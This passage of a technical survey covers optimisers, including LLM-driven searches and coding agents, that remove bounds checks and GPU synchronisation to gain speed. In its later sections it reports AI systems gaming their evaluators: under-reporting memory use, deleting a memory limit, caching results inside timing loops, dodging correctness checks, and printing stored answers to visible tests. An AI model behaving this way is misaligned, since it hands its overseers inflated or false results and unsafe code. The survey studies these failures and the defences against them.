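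One developer took a bolder approach in a research interpreter written in Rust, which runs programs in a small language based on Smalltalk. A compiler turns each program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and the interpreter carries these out one at a time. An instruction that needs an argument gives the argument's position in a list. The interpreter used to look up that position with a bounds check, which returned an `Option`, and then unwrap the result. The developer replaced both steps with a single unchecked lookup. The change took about three lines and gave a median speedup of 5%, although the developer had expected 1% at best. Similar changes to local variables and constants also helped, but unchecked access to object fields made little difference.

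The developer removed the checks because the bytecode compiler only generates references to arguments that exist. It also ends every method with a return instruction, so the interpreter should never read past the last instruction. A faulty jump instruction could still send the interpreter to a position that does not exist. The developer knew this but trusted the compiler, and accepted that a compiler bug might now cause a segmentation fault instead of a clean error.

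Other instructions rely on the same assumption. One duplicates the top item of a stack. The interpreter now reads that item without a check, at the index equal to the stack's length minus one. If a bug left the stack empty, subtracting one from zero would wrap round to a huge number in an optimised build, and the interpreter would read from that index.

The new lookup function is unsound by Rust's definition, because it is a safe function and any safe code could call it with a bad position. That may be acceptable in a research project with no users, and the risk is smaller because the developer also wrote the bytecode compiler. The developer kept the check on writes to local variables in debug builds, which are used during development, so a bad position there would still cause a panic. The interpreter would be dangerous if it loaded bytecode from strangers, because an attacker could then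 choose the positions.

An automated search could have produced the same three lines. But the developer could say which component was supposed to guarantee the condition and why, and knew where the argument was weak. When a search keeps a deletion because the tests passed, whoever maintains the code gets no such argument.

### Proving a check redundant

A check is redundant if its condition holds every time the program reaches it, for every input the program accepts. Passing tests cannot establish this. Davis and colleagues built a compiler pass for Rust that shows what a proof requires. The pass keeps one copy of a loop with checks and one without.

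In the simplest case, an index starts at s and changes by the same step d each time round a loop. The loop runs at most N times, and the array's length B stays fixed. The index moves in only one direction, so if its first and last values are in range, all the values between them are too. One test before the loop is therefore enough:

s < B and s + d·(N − 1) < B

Suppose a loop reads every third element, starting at index 0, and runs 30 times, so its last index is 87. If the array has 90 elements, both conditions hold, and the program can run the copy of the loop that has no checks. If the array has only 80 elements, the second condition fails, and the program runs the original loop, which works normally up to index 78 and panics at 81, as it would have before the optimisation. The pass must also rule out overflow, because an index that grows too large for its number type can wrap round to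 a small value. It therefore calculates the last index in a wider type and tests whether the result fits the original one.

Another rule deals with selection sort, where the program remembers the position of the smallest element so far. This position changes irregularly, so the first rule does not apply. But it always starts as the outer loop's index and changes only to values of the inner loop's index, so it stays in range if both indices do. Rust's standard compiler had kept the bounds check on this position, although the check could never fail.

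A third rule covers merging two sorted lists. The output position advances only when one of the two input positions does, so it can never advance further than the two combined. If the output has room for both lists, its bounds check is redundant too.

These rules cover only certain patterns, and proving that two whole programs behave the same is much harder. Liou and colleagues explain that optimisers which check each rewrite with a logical solver have mostly handled programs of under 200 lines. GPU code is harder to check because the communication between threads must also be described in logical form. GEVO relied on tests because they work on larger programs, but tests can't guarantee that the optimised program behaves like the original.

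The pass by Davis and colleagues had no effect on matrix multiplication. The program stores each row as a separate array, and the inner loop accesses a different row on every step, so no single test before the loop can show that the index is within bounds for every row.

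## Removing synchronisation

When a barrier is missing, the outcome depends on the order in which threads run as well as on the input. An evaluator that runs a candidate a few times and compares outputs therefore tests only the thread orders that occurred in those runs. A missing bounds check is easier to test for, because it causes failures only on particular inputs and a tester knows what kind of input to try.

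### Barriers, warps and atomic operations

A GPU runs a kernel's threads in blocks, each with its own shared memory. The usual CUDA barrier, `__syncthreads()`, synchronises all the threads in a block. The hardware divides each block into warps of 32 threads, which execute the same instruction together where possible. Another barrier, `__syncwarp()`, synchronises only threads within one warp.

An atomic operation combines a read, a change and a write into one indivisible step, so two threads adding to a shared counter cannot lose an addition. Atomic operations don't determine the order of the additions, so a program that depends on the order still needs a barrier or a lock.

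Recent GPUs also have separate units that copy data or multiply matrices while the threads do other work. A thread that starts such an operation must wait for it to finish before using the result.

*ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that a few loose fence instructions, which force memory operations to take effect in order, reduced one kernel's performance by more than 10%. Tightening them was a legitimate optimisation, but deleting a necessary fence would introduce a race.

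### Why a missing barrier can pass its tests

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that starts a matrix multiplication on a separate unit and then copies out the product. If the kernel omits the wait between these steps, the copying may begin before the multiplication is done. But if the matrix unit always happens to finish first on the test machine, every output there is correct.

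Wu and colleagues found a similar fault in FlashMLA, a library of kernels for the attention step of language models. Threads exchanged values through a shared buffer inside a loop and reused the buffer after the loop, with no barrier in between. On an Nvidia B200, the kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests. When they inserted a delay before some threads' final read, the kernel gave wrong outputs on 637 of the same tests. The delay only caused an execution order that the program already allowed. With a barrier added, the kernel passed all 1,534 tests under the same delay.

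Software can also hide a missing wait. One example in CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels, released memory without first waiting for a read to finish. The compiler in CUDA 13.2 inserted the wait itself, so correcting the source code did not change the machine code. The original code worked only because the compiler added a wait that it was not required to add.

An, Wang and Qian (2026) report in *AccelSync* that outputs on Huawei's Ascend accelerators varied between runs, as would be expected if a synchronisation were missing. They could not reproduce the variation after a driver upgrade, which may have removed the cause or only changed the timing.

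### Redundant barriers in nw

Removing barriers was one of the most common optimisations GEVO found. Three of the published examples come from Rodinia, a suite of GPU benchmarks, and one from the sequence-alignment library ADEPT. The table lists them in rough order of risk.

| Program | Task | What GEVO removed | What the code now relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| nw | Aligning two sequences | Two of three block barriers | The remaining barrier |
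| lud | Splitting a matrix into two triangular ones | A block barrier | Threads of a warp moving in step |
| ADEPT | Aligning DNA or protein sequences | A warp-level synchronisation | Undocumented scheduling |
| hot | Simulating temperatures on a chip | A barrier inside the kernel | Errors staying small |

For Rodinia, GEVO's default mode rejected any version whose output differed at all from the original's. The tests were the benchmark's own inputs and three randomly generated sets, with further random sets held out until the end.

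In nw, each thread copies three values into shared memory, and the original program had a barrier after each copy. The copies go to different places, and no thread reads any of them until after the third barrier, so the last barrier is enough. A reader can verify this for every input and GPU from the code alone. Removing nw's unneeded barriers by hand nearly doubled the improvement from full compiler optimisation.

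Redundant synchronisation is common even in expert code. Wu and colleagues tried deleting synchronisation points one at a time from 95 kernels, and kept a deletion only if their tool could still prove that the kernel was free of races and similar faults for the given input sizes. They removed 37.7% of the synchronisation points that the kernels executed. Across the 83 kernels that changed, runtime fell by a median of 1.0% and at most 15%. A search can therefore find safe gains in kernels that experts have already tuned, but they are usually small.

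### Threads moving in step in lud

The program lud uses blocks of 32 threads, so each block is a single warp. GEVO removed a block barrier, and the program then relied on the warp's threads advancing together. This was a reasonable assumption on the Nvidia P100 used for the search, because GPUs of that generation, called Pascal, kept one program counter per warp, recording which instruction all 32 threads had reached.

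In 2017, Nvidia's Volta generation gave each thread its own program counter, a change known as independent thread scheduling. *Predictive Data Race Detection for GPUs* (2021) has a small example of code that this affects. Two threads share an array with two slots. Each thread writes 2 to its own slot and then 1 to the other's. If the threads run in lockstep, both write their 2s before either writes a 1, and the array ends as 1, 1. If thread 0 finishes before thread 1 starts, thread 1 overwrites thread 0's 1 with a 2, and the array ends as 1, 2.

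Nvidia's documentation warns that programs like the edited lud can fail. *Advanced Kernel Programming* states that independent thread scheduling can break code that assumes lockstep, and tells developers to synchronise such code explicitly with `__syncwarp()`. *Using CUDA Warp-Level Primitives* adds that implicit lockstep behaviour may change between chips, CUDA toolkit releases, or even runs. The *Volta Tuning Guide* lists data corruption as one possible result for older code that exchanges values within a warp.

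Human programmers have made the same assumption as GEVO. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) points to a widely cited GPU programming tutorial that relies on warp-level synchronisation no longer available after CUDA 9.0.

The edited lud might still work on a newer GPU. Liou and colleagues published results for it only on the P100, but *Characterizing Warp Divergence from Pascal to Blackwell* (Dale, 2026) suggests that newer chips behave quite regularly. In one test, some threads of a warp waited for a result that another thread was producing. Even when the producer needed ten million steps, the waiting threads checked at most twice before they found the result. The GPU had evidently finished the producer's path before giving the others much time.

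This regularity makes a missing warp-level synchronisation harder to find. If the hardware runs threads in the same order every time, repeating a test a thousand times adds little evidence about how the code behaves in any other order. Nvidia hasn't published how it schedules threads within a warp. *Control Flow Management in Modern GPUs* (2024) argues that any design is plausible if it respects explicit synchronisation and avoids the deadlocks of earlier chips, so a future chip could use a different order without violating any guarantee.

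The compiler's behaviour has already changed. Dale found that when only some threads of a warp exchange values, and the data determines which ones, the compiler adds an explicit synchronisation instruction for Blackwell, the newest generation tested. It adds none when compiling the same source code for the two previous generations, Ampere and Hopper.

Nvidia describes a compiler setting that restores Pascal's scheduling on Volta, mainly to help developers find this kind of fault. Dale reports that current toolchains no longer target Pascal, so the setting is unlikely to be a lasting solution. Replacing the block barrier with `__syncwarp()` would be better. On older chips, the compiler may omit some `__syncwarp()` instructions where the hardware doesn't need them, so the safe version isn't necessarily slower there.

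### A broken rule in ADEPT

The hand-tuned version of ADEPT passes values directly between the registers of threads in the same warp, without going through shared memory. To do this, the program must know which threads are taking part. The function `__activemask()` returns the threads that happen to be running together at that moment, while `__ballot_sync()` makes a specified set of threads wait for each other and then returns the ones that meet a condition. ADEPT's developers had used both functions.

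GEVO removed the call to `__ballot_sync()`. This made this version of ADEPT 4% faster on the V100, a Volta chip, but no faster on the P100, which suggests that the call made threads wait only on the newer chip. The 4% was a meaningful part of the total improvement on the V100, which was 17%.

The edited program passed every test, and ADEPT's tests are far more extensive than those for the other programs here. But Liou and colleagues note that the edit violates Nvidia's programming guide. They could not determine when removing the synchronisation would be safe, because the design of Volta's scheduler is proprietary.

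Nvidia gives an example of what can go wrong when a program relies on `__activemask()` alone. The threads in a warp add up a list of numbers, calling `__activemask()` inside a branch to identify which threads are taking part. If only some of them execute the call together, each group produces its own partial sum. ADEPT exchanges values rather than adding them up, so its failure would look different, but without `__ballot_sync()` it may also depend on the threads happening to execute together.

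The edit to lud relied on a property of the chip used in the search. GEVO's edit to ADEPT broke a rule that applied even to the chip on which it saved time. The tests could not distinguish either edit from the harmless removal in nw.

### The 1% error mode and hot

GEVO also has a mode for programs that can tolerate small errors. It treats runtime and error as separate objectives and favours versions that no other version beats on both. For Rodinia, the error is the largest difference from the original program's output on any test, and GEVO rejects any version whose error exceeds 1%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this limit arbitrarily.

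This tolerance raised the average improvement across the suite only from 49.48% to 51.08%. Most of the increase came from two programs, lud and hot. The improvement in lud rose from 17% to 26.5% because GEVO reused results from earlier iterations of a loop. The improvement in hot rose from 27.3% to 38% because GEVO removed more synchronisation.

The program `hot` divides a chip into a grid and gives each spot its own thread. On every time step, each thread updates its spot's temperature using the temperatures of the surrounding air and the neighbouring spots. After a barrier inside the kernel was removed, a thread could read a neighbouring spot's temperature before that spot's thread had updated it. The outputs then varied slightly from run to run but always stayed within the 1% limit.

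Liou and colleagues offer two explanations for why the errors stay small. One is that relaunching the kernel also synchronises all the program's threads, and this still happens every other time step. The other is that neighbouring spots have little influence on each other in this simulation. The air is at 80 kelvin and most of the chip is between 320 and 345 kelvin, while neighbouring spots usually differ by less than 10. Using a slightly outdated temperature for a neighbour therefore changes the result very little.

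The second explanation depends on the chip being simulated. In a chip with sharper hot spots, neighbours would have more influence, and the error might grow. The 1% limit also applies only to the runs that GEVO measured, so the error could exceed it if the threads ran in an order that never occurred during testing. The rounding error of a sequential program, by contrast, would be the same each time.

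The search can also reduce errors that it introduced earlier. In one run on hot that the researchers traced in detail, the error rose in generations 5 and 34, and later edits reduced it. Three important edits produced an error of about 0.3% when applied separately but less than 0.1% together. A stricter error limit from the start would have prevented GEVO from finding this combination. This is a reason to tolerate some error during a search, as long as someone checks the final program more strictly.

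Tolerance is easier to justify when the error measure is what the user cares about. For a program that trains a handwriting recogniser, GEVO measured the trained model's accuracy instead of comparing raw outputs. It found a version whose main kernel ran 3.24 times faster because training stopped earlier, and accuracy on the official test images rose from 98.37% to 98.5%. This change didn't involve a race, but accuracy would also be a fair way to judge a race in a training program.

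### Algorithms that tolerate races

Liou and colleagues defend the edit to hot by citing a well-known result about training without locks. In *HOGWILD!*, Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011) studied stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by making many small corrections to a list of numbers. In their method, each processor reads the numbers it needs, calculates a correction from one piece of data, and adds it to the shared list without waiting for the others, so some corrections are based on outdated values.

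They proved that this still works if the data is sparse, meaning that each correction touches only a few of the numbers. Compared with no delay at all, the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy grows by a factor of

1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

Here τ is the longest delay, counted in updates, between reading the values and applying the correction. Ω is the largest number of values that any one piece of data uses. Δ is the largest share of the data that uses any single value, and ρ is the largest share that overlaps with any one piece.

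If τ is 4, each piece of data touches ten numbers, and each number appears in only one piece in a million, the factor is about 2. If every piece instead touches every one of 1,000 numbers, the factor is about 96,000 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In experiments on sparse problems, the lock-free method was about ten times faster than methods with locks.

The proof also requires the function that training minimises to be strongly convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The step size must suit the delay, and each individual addition must be atomic. Niu and colleagues removed the locks around whole corrections but kept the additions atomic. A search that also made the additions non-atomic would lose the guarantee, perhaps without failing a test.

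The theorem does not cover hot, which simulates heat and doesn't train anything. Liou and colleagues use the theorem only to make it plausible that a program with races can be reliable when someone has worked out why. Some races are harmless for simpler reasons. *LARK* (2026) describes a softmax kernel in which a thread reads a value that another may be writing, but then discards it. The checking tool still rejected the kernel, because it checks which memory the threads access, not whether they use the values.

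The GEVO researchers call removing synchronisation risky, because it depends on how the application, the hardware and the system software interact. They exclude uses where correctness is critical, such as the inner loops of aircraft software. They suggest further checks before wide deployment, including program analysis that highlights differences from the original and new tests generated specifically for synchronisation. These checks would matter most in cases like lud and ADEPT, where the outputs showed no sign of a problem.

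### Races in expert-written kernels

Experts also leave out necessary synchronisation. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, posted on PyTorch's developer forum in April 2026, describes kernels that stay on the GPU and process one tile of data after another. A copying unit loads a tile into shared memory, the threads read it and wait at a barrier, and one thread then triggers the unit to load the next tile into the same place.

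This is unsafe even though every thread passes the barrier before the next load begins, because the barrier orders only the threads' own operations. The copying unit accesses memory by a separate route, which Nvidia calls the async proxy, and Nvidia guarantees no order between the two routes without a special fence. The fence has to come before the barrier, so that every thread's reads are complete before the next load. Some of PyTorch's kernels lacked the fence and occasionally produced wrong outputs.

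The developers then searched other codebases and fixed the same fault in two more libraries, FBGEMM and torchao. Nvidia's race detector had missed it. The post begins with the guess that "probably no one really understands CUDA's async proxy". Most matrix-multiplication kernels don't have this problem because they pass the loaded data straight to units with their own fences, which developers tend to know about.

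Wu and colleagues looked for related faults in 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers. The kernels were written by experts, compilers and AI agents. Their tool flagged 64 configurations for potential problems, including 18 possible races and 33 cases in which memory might be released or reused at the wrong time. Developers confirmed and fixed faults in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM, which are all widely used.

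Experts also make synchronisation mistakes, so a barrier missing from a search's output may already have been missing from the starting program. Generated code may still be less safe than expert code. On Huawei's accelerators, An and colleagues flagged synchronisation hazards in 3 of 6,292 production kernels (0.048%) and in 19.2% of 120 kernels written by language models. The rate was about 400 times higher for the generated kernels, though the comparison is uneven because production kernels have usually been through review and long use.

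## What has been observed in LLM-driven optimisers

GEVO, which removed SIMCoV's boundary check, edits code at random, and a language model may make different mistakes. Published accounts of LLM-driven search describe many memory errors and many cases of specification gaming, but far fewer cases that are both, where a memory error survived because it raised the score. The distinction matters because better models and tests should reduce ordinary bugs, while a fault that raises the score will tend to return as long as it continues to do so.

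### Cache policies written by Claude Opus 4.5

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to write eviction policies, the rules for what to remove from a full cache to make room for something new. The evaluator ran each policy in the libCacheSim simulator on ten recorded sequences of storage requests and scored it by its miss rate, the share of requests for objects that were not in the cache. A policy's speed did not affect its score.

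In the first trial, a simple evolutionary loop ran for fifty rounds and produced one policy per round. Each policy had to declare how many bytes of extra data it kept for each object, because these bytes count towards the cache's size limit. Several policies, including the best, declared 16 bytes but kept up to 40, so the simulator let the cache hold more objects than it had room for, which inflated their measured performance. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected this by hand, the best policy beat the simplest baseline, which evicts the oldest object first, by 1.2% to 13.66%.

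The false figure raised the score, but it broke a limit on memory use, not memory safety. Selection may not have caused it either. If all fifty policies under-reported, according to the paper's appendix, the search never had an accurate one to reject. The appendix and main text give different improvement figures for both trials, so the exact gains are uncertain.

In the second trial, the researchers used Claude Code, an agent that can read a whole codebase and run commands, to write ten policies. Each took 11 to 28 minutes and cost about $3.20. These policies did not under-report their extra data, but four of them changed internal simulator values that a policy may only read, and one contained a double free, meaning that it released the same piece of memory twice. The system may then allocate that memory to two parts of the program at once, and each can overwrite the other's data.

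The double free was in the second-best policy, and no test triggered it. libCacheSim removes objects either by having the policy choose one to evict when the cache is full or by deleting a particular object by its ID. The evaluator used only the first method, and the bug was in the code for the second. That code never ran during evaluation and so couldn't affect the score, which makes this an ordinary bug that the search could not detect. Some policies from the fifty-round trial also had memory-safety bugs and passed without crashing, though the paper gives no count. Dwivedula and colleagues concluded that compiling and testing were not enough, and designed a restricted policy language that rules out such errors.

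### Memory bugs and a deleted limit

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar bugs from a Berkeley group that tried three open-source search systems on ten problems. One problem was congestion control, which decides how fast computers in a data centre send data to each other. With one of the search systems, ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5 wrote code that used an item after erasing it from a collection, and code that followed a null pointer. Gemini 3's programs had neither fault. The paper does not give the number of bugs.

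Cheng and colleagues blame the length and complexity of GPT-5's code. Its programs averaged 461 lines over all ten problems, against 289 for Gemini 3. On congestion control, however, the averages were 415 and 387, so length doesn't explain much unless the gap was wider among the ShinkaEvolve programs. Speed is an even less likely explanation, because the score rewarded high throughput and short queues in a simulated network, and leaving out a check for a missing pointer would have improved it little or not at all.

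Another of their cases looks more like a deleted safety check. The problem, called Prism, was to place several language models on a group of GPUs without exceeding any GPU's memory. The search could rewrite the whole file, and one candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Any code that read the limit then raised an error, but the candidate caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer applied.

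Here the search did gain by removing a constraint. The program only planned a placement in a simulator, so it never accessed invalid memory, but if deployed, it might have assigned a GPU more than it could hold. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file rewrites led to more and subtler gaming than edits confined to marked blocks. Keeping the memory limit outside those blocks would have prevented the model from changing it.

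### A faster loop with a hidden size requirement

A search can also introduce an unchecked assumption without deleting anything. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 30 evolved programs from three search systems, two language models and five applications. They looked for valid inputs on which an evolved program did worse than the human-written original, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. Of these, 25 were slowdowns, 11 were increases in memory use, 6 were worse solutions, and 7 were crashes or other outright failures.

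The closest LLM counterpart to SIMCoV is one of the crashes, which occurred in a load balancer for language models that are split into parts called experts. Busy experts need several copies so that different GPUs can share their work. The original program adds one copy at a time and recalculates which expert is busiest before each addition. The evolved version, written by Claude Opus 4.6, calculates the loads once, lists the busiest experts, and fills up to 20 places from that list.

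The optimised program works only if the list has an entry for every place. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with 8 experts and 288 places, the list had 8 entries, but the loop still counted to 20 and indexed past the end of the list. The original program handled the same input correctly.

The score for this task combined the quality of the balance with the time taken to compute it. Calculating the loads once for every 20 copies saves work, so speed probably helped this version win, although nobody measured the effect of that change separately. The damage was limited because the program was in Python, which checks indices and stopped it with an error. Without that check, the same loop would have made an invalid memory access.

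The 25 slowdowns also show the risk of basing scores on small tests. Some evolved programs replaced a simple rule with an elaborate search that did well on the benchmark but took far longer on larger inputs. In those cases, the evaluator failed to protect even the programs' speed outside the conditions it measured.

### Wafer's 104-fold speedup

*Case Study* (2026), from Wafer, describes a memory error involving the company's agent, which writes GPU kernels. The task came from KernelBench, a public benchmark in which language models write faster replacements for operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The agent had to combine a matrix multiplication, a step that randomly sets some values to zero, and a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one.

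The AMD chip allows each group of threads 65,536 bytes of shared memory. The kernel filled all of this with 16,384 numbers at four bytes each, then exceeded the limit by 256 bytes because it also declared two arrays of 32 numbers for intermediate results. The version of AMD's runtime software then in use launched the kernel anyway. According to Wafer, the kernel read and wrote uninitialised memory when it used these two arrays. The kernel returned meaningless output after 0.020 milliseconds, and the evaluator recorded a speedup of 104.89 times.

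The output passed the correctness test because the test tolerated any error up to 0.001. The 16,384 shares add up to one, so a typical share is about 0.00006, and even an output of all zeros would probably have passed.

Wafer's engineers noticed the problem only because the speedup was implausible. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 34 billion multiplications, far more than the chip can do in 0.020 milliseconds. They ran the kernel through their existing defences against cheating, and it passed again. On the next major version of AMD's software, it crashed immediately because that version does not launch kernels that exceed the shared memory limit.

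Wafer then added a determinism check. Its evaluator already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs. It now requires the outputs to match bit for bit when the inputs and random seed are the same. The faulty kernel read whatever data was at the overflowing addresses, and that data changed between runs, so the kernel failed this check even on the older software. Wafer also clears cached memory between runs, because leftover data could otherwise make the outputs agree by chance.

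This is the clearest public case of code with a memory error getting a top score. Any search that kept the fastest passing candidate would have kept this code. But nothing suggests that the agent gave up a safeguard to save time. The two small arrays are a normal part of computing a softmax, and the agent apparently miscounted the space for them.

A determinism check finds only faults whose effects vary from run to run. In an example from Driscoll and colleagues, 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 elements. On three recent generations of Nvidia GPUs, the 16 invalid reads returned zeros and raised no error. A kernel with that fault could pass Wafer's check every time. The check would, however, reject GEVO's version of `hot`, because its outputs varied slightly between runs.

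### Wider audits of generated kernels

The cases so far are single programs that someone happened to inspect, but *KernelArmor* (2026) reports an automated memory and thread safety audit of 740 implementations containing 1,370 CUDA kernels. Language models had generated 648 of the implementations for KernelBench, and the rest came from production-grade code and current AI workloads. The paper describes the rate of potential bugs in agent-written kernels as high. The findings include null accesses, invalid pointers and memory races.

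An audit of finished kernels can't show how the bugs got there. The same bugs could appear because the model writes unsafe kernels even without pressure for speed, or because the search strips out checks to make the kernels faster. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing kernels from the same model with and without that pressure.

*OptiML* (2026), which describes a CUDA optimiser, warns that edits which remove bounds checks, change synchronisation or make updates non-atomic can cause races, and that such kernels often pass on some runs and fail on others. The optimiser therefore repeats its tests with different random seeds and rejects any candidate whose results are inconsistent. *OptiML* doesn't report how often such edits occurred.

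### Gaming the evaluator

There is far more evidence of gaming that has little to do with memory safety. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels, reports a related flaw in KernelBench. The evaluator ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, and the candidate could receive the same memory for its output. That memory was not reinitialised and still contained the right answer, so a kernel that wrote nothing could pass.

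Kevin's developers fixed this flaw. They also enlarged the inputs of many tasks, because kernel launch time had made up much of the measured runtime, and isolated the evaluation so that an illegal memory access in a candidate could not crash the whole training run. Such accesses were evidently common enough to plan for, although a candidate gains nothing from an access that makes it crash.

CUDA-L1, another system trained by reinforcement learning in 2025, produced kernels that moved work to parts of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not measure. Wafer's evaluator repeated its timings to catch such tricks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of gaming seen in training. In some, the model called the operation it was supposed to replace or added an optimised branch that never ran. The developers looked for such cases by analysing which code can run and by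 using a second language model as a judge.

Similar behaviour occurs outside GPU code. In the *GSO* benchmark (2025), an agent must try to match a human expert's speedup of a real software project while keeping the code correct. *PerfAgent* (2026) tested agents on GSO and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. The most common trick was to store results inside the timing loop, so that later repetitions did no work. SWE-fficiency's detector, which looks for code that behaves differently when timed, missed this trick. GSO's detector, a language model that reads the code, was better at finding it.

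These tricks resemble the stored Fibonacci number at Datadog more than the missing check in SIMCoV. They should be more common than deleted checks because skipping the work saves more time than skipping the checks on it. In the Rust programs that Davis and colleagues measured, removing bounds checks gave at most about a threefold speedup, while a kernel that returns a stored answer can be a hundred times faster. As long as the evaluator has a loophole of that size, a search is unlikely to settle on deleting checks.

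Cases of evaluator gaming show that searches exploit whatever the score fails to check, but they provide little evidence about memory safety once developers close the easy loopholes. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) gives some idea of how much gaming remains after that. It confirmed six cases (1.3%) among 453 kernels that had passed stricter hidden tests and still beat a stronger baseline. The language models judging these kernels checked for false speed and memory-use figures, so the other 447 could still contain unsafe memory accesses.

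### Gains that disappear in real use

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tried to measure how often an optimiser's improvements are real. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint this study of theirs as an appendix to their later work, *SpecBench*. They gave agents a public score to improve and kept a second score private. For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. For ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling, packing and similar problems, the public score used some of the test cases and the private score used all of them.

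Three language models worked on each task for 100 steps, and the researchers repeated each run three times. They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not. By this definition, reward hacking made up 73.8% of KernelBench results and 46.8% of ALE-Bench results. On KernelBench, the share of tasks whose public score improved exceeded the share whose private score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. Longer searches therefore kept raising the public score after most of the real improvement was over.

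The definition covers much more than cheating. If a kernel takes up 1% of a model's training time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast, training takes only 0.5% less time. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, so the kernel might count as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues also mention edits that are closer to the usual meaning of the term, which switched off the calculations needed for training, lowered numerical precision, or worked only for a narrow range of array sizes. A kernel of the last kind may contain the sort of unchecked assumption that broke SIMCoV, but the researchers did not look for invalid memory accesses.

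The researchers also tested whether self-review reduced reward hacking. At certain points, they showed the model the history of its edits and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the model said yes, they added its criticism to later prompts. The tests and scoring stayed the same. The table gives the reward-hacking rate for all three models combined.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
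|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With a 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With a 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each improvement had the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. A 15% chance of review helped with kernels while 10% and 20% did not, which is hard to explain. The apparent benefit may depend on details specific to this experiment, so self-review looks like a weak safeguard while the score still rewards the same behaviour.

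The main part of *SpecBench* describes a search that chose a worse program over a better one. The task was to write a C compiler. At one point the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it. The experiment did not measure speed, but the same mechanism would favour a program without safety checks over one with them.

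Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, under human supervision, to handle a large suite of valid programs. It handled most valid programs correctly, including over 97% of those that combined several language features. But it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The checks that would reject them were missing from the start because no test required them, not because a search had removed them to save time.

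### Asking a model for faster code

A model has to propose code that lacks a check before selection can favour that code. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, provide the best evidence on how readily a model does this. They took ten security-critical pieces of C and Java code that reviewers and analysis tools had found free of vulnerabilities. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. One set of prompts asked for faster code that used less memory and kept the same functionality. The others asked for new features, better security, or simply better code.

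After each round, the researchers looked for vulnerabilities with automated tools and by hand. The numbers of memory-safety faults below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| What the prompt asked for | All vulnerabilities | Memory-safety faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 124 | 53 | 42.7% |
| New features | 158 | 20 | 12.6% |
| Better security | 38 | 6 | 15.8% |
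| General improvement | 67 | 13 | 19.4% |

Requests for efficiency led to about four times as many memory-safety faults as requests for general improvement, and to the largest number of critical vulnerabilities, 37 out of 124. In one example, the model began with a safe memory allocation function and removed its bounds checking in the first round to improve performance. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory pool, which contained several use-after-free faults, where a program keeps using memory it has already freed.

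The results show no similar pattern for synchronisation. Concurrency faults and race conditions together made up only about 7% of the vulnerabilities under efficiency prompts, while concurrency faults alone made up 30% under prompts for new features. But few of the ten pieces of code obviously used threads, so the model had little opportunity to remove locks.

This experiment had no selection step. Nobody timed the code, so it isn't known whether removing the bounds checks made the function faster. The code also became more complex over the ten rounds, and the number of vulnerabilities rose with complexity, which may account for some of the later faults. But GPT-4o removed the bounds checks in the example in the first round, before complexity could build up, when prompted only for speed and unchanged behaviour. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may introduce fewer vulnerabilities.

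In GEVO's experiments, selection kept a program with a check deleted, and in those by Shukla and colleagues, a language model deleted a check when asked for speed. An LLM-driven search combines selection with a language model, so it would be surprising if it never produced the same fault. How often it does so is unknown. Rust would be a good language for measuring this, because calls such as `get_unchecked` and `unwrap_unchecked` are easy to count in source code. A fair test would run the same model on the same programs with and without a score for speed, and compare the number of unchecked calls in the selected programs. No public count of this kind has been found for Rust code that a language model evolved for speed alone.

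## Why tests miss these faults and how they surface

Counting unchecked calls shows which conditions a program no longer checks, but not whether any of them can fail. Developers usually rely on tests to find that out, but a test can pass because the condition held on its inputs, or because the condition failed and the output was still close enough to the expected result. Typical kernel tests make both more likely because they use one array size, a few random inputs, a loose tolerance and a single machine.

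### The KernelBench audit

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (2026), Microsoft researchers Martínez and Sorensen audited the tests in KernelBench, the benchmark that many kernel optimisers use to score their output. They reviewed generated kernels and reran suspicious ones on other inputs. They also planted faults, such as off-by-one indices, mishandled matrix edges and missing barriers, in simple kernels that they had checked by hand.

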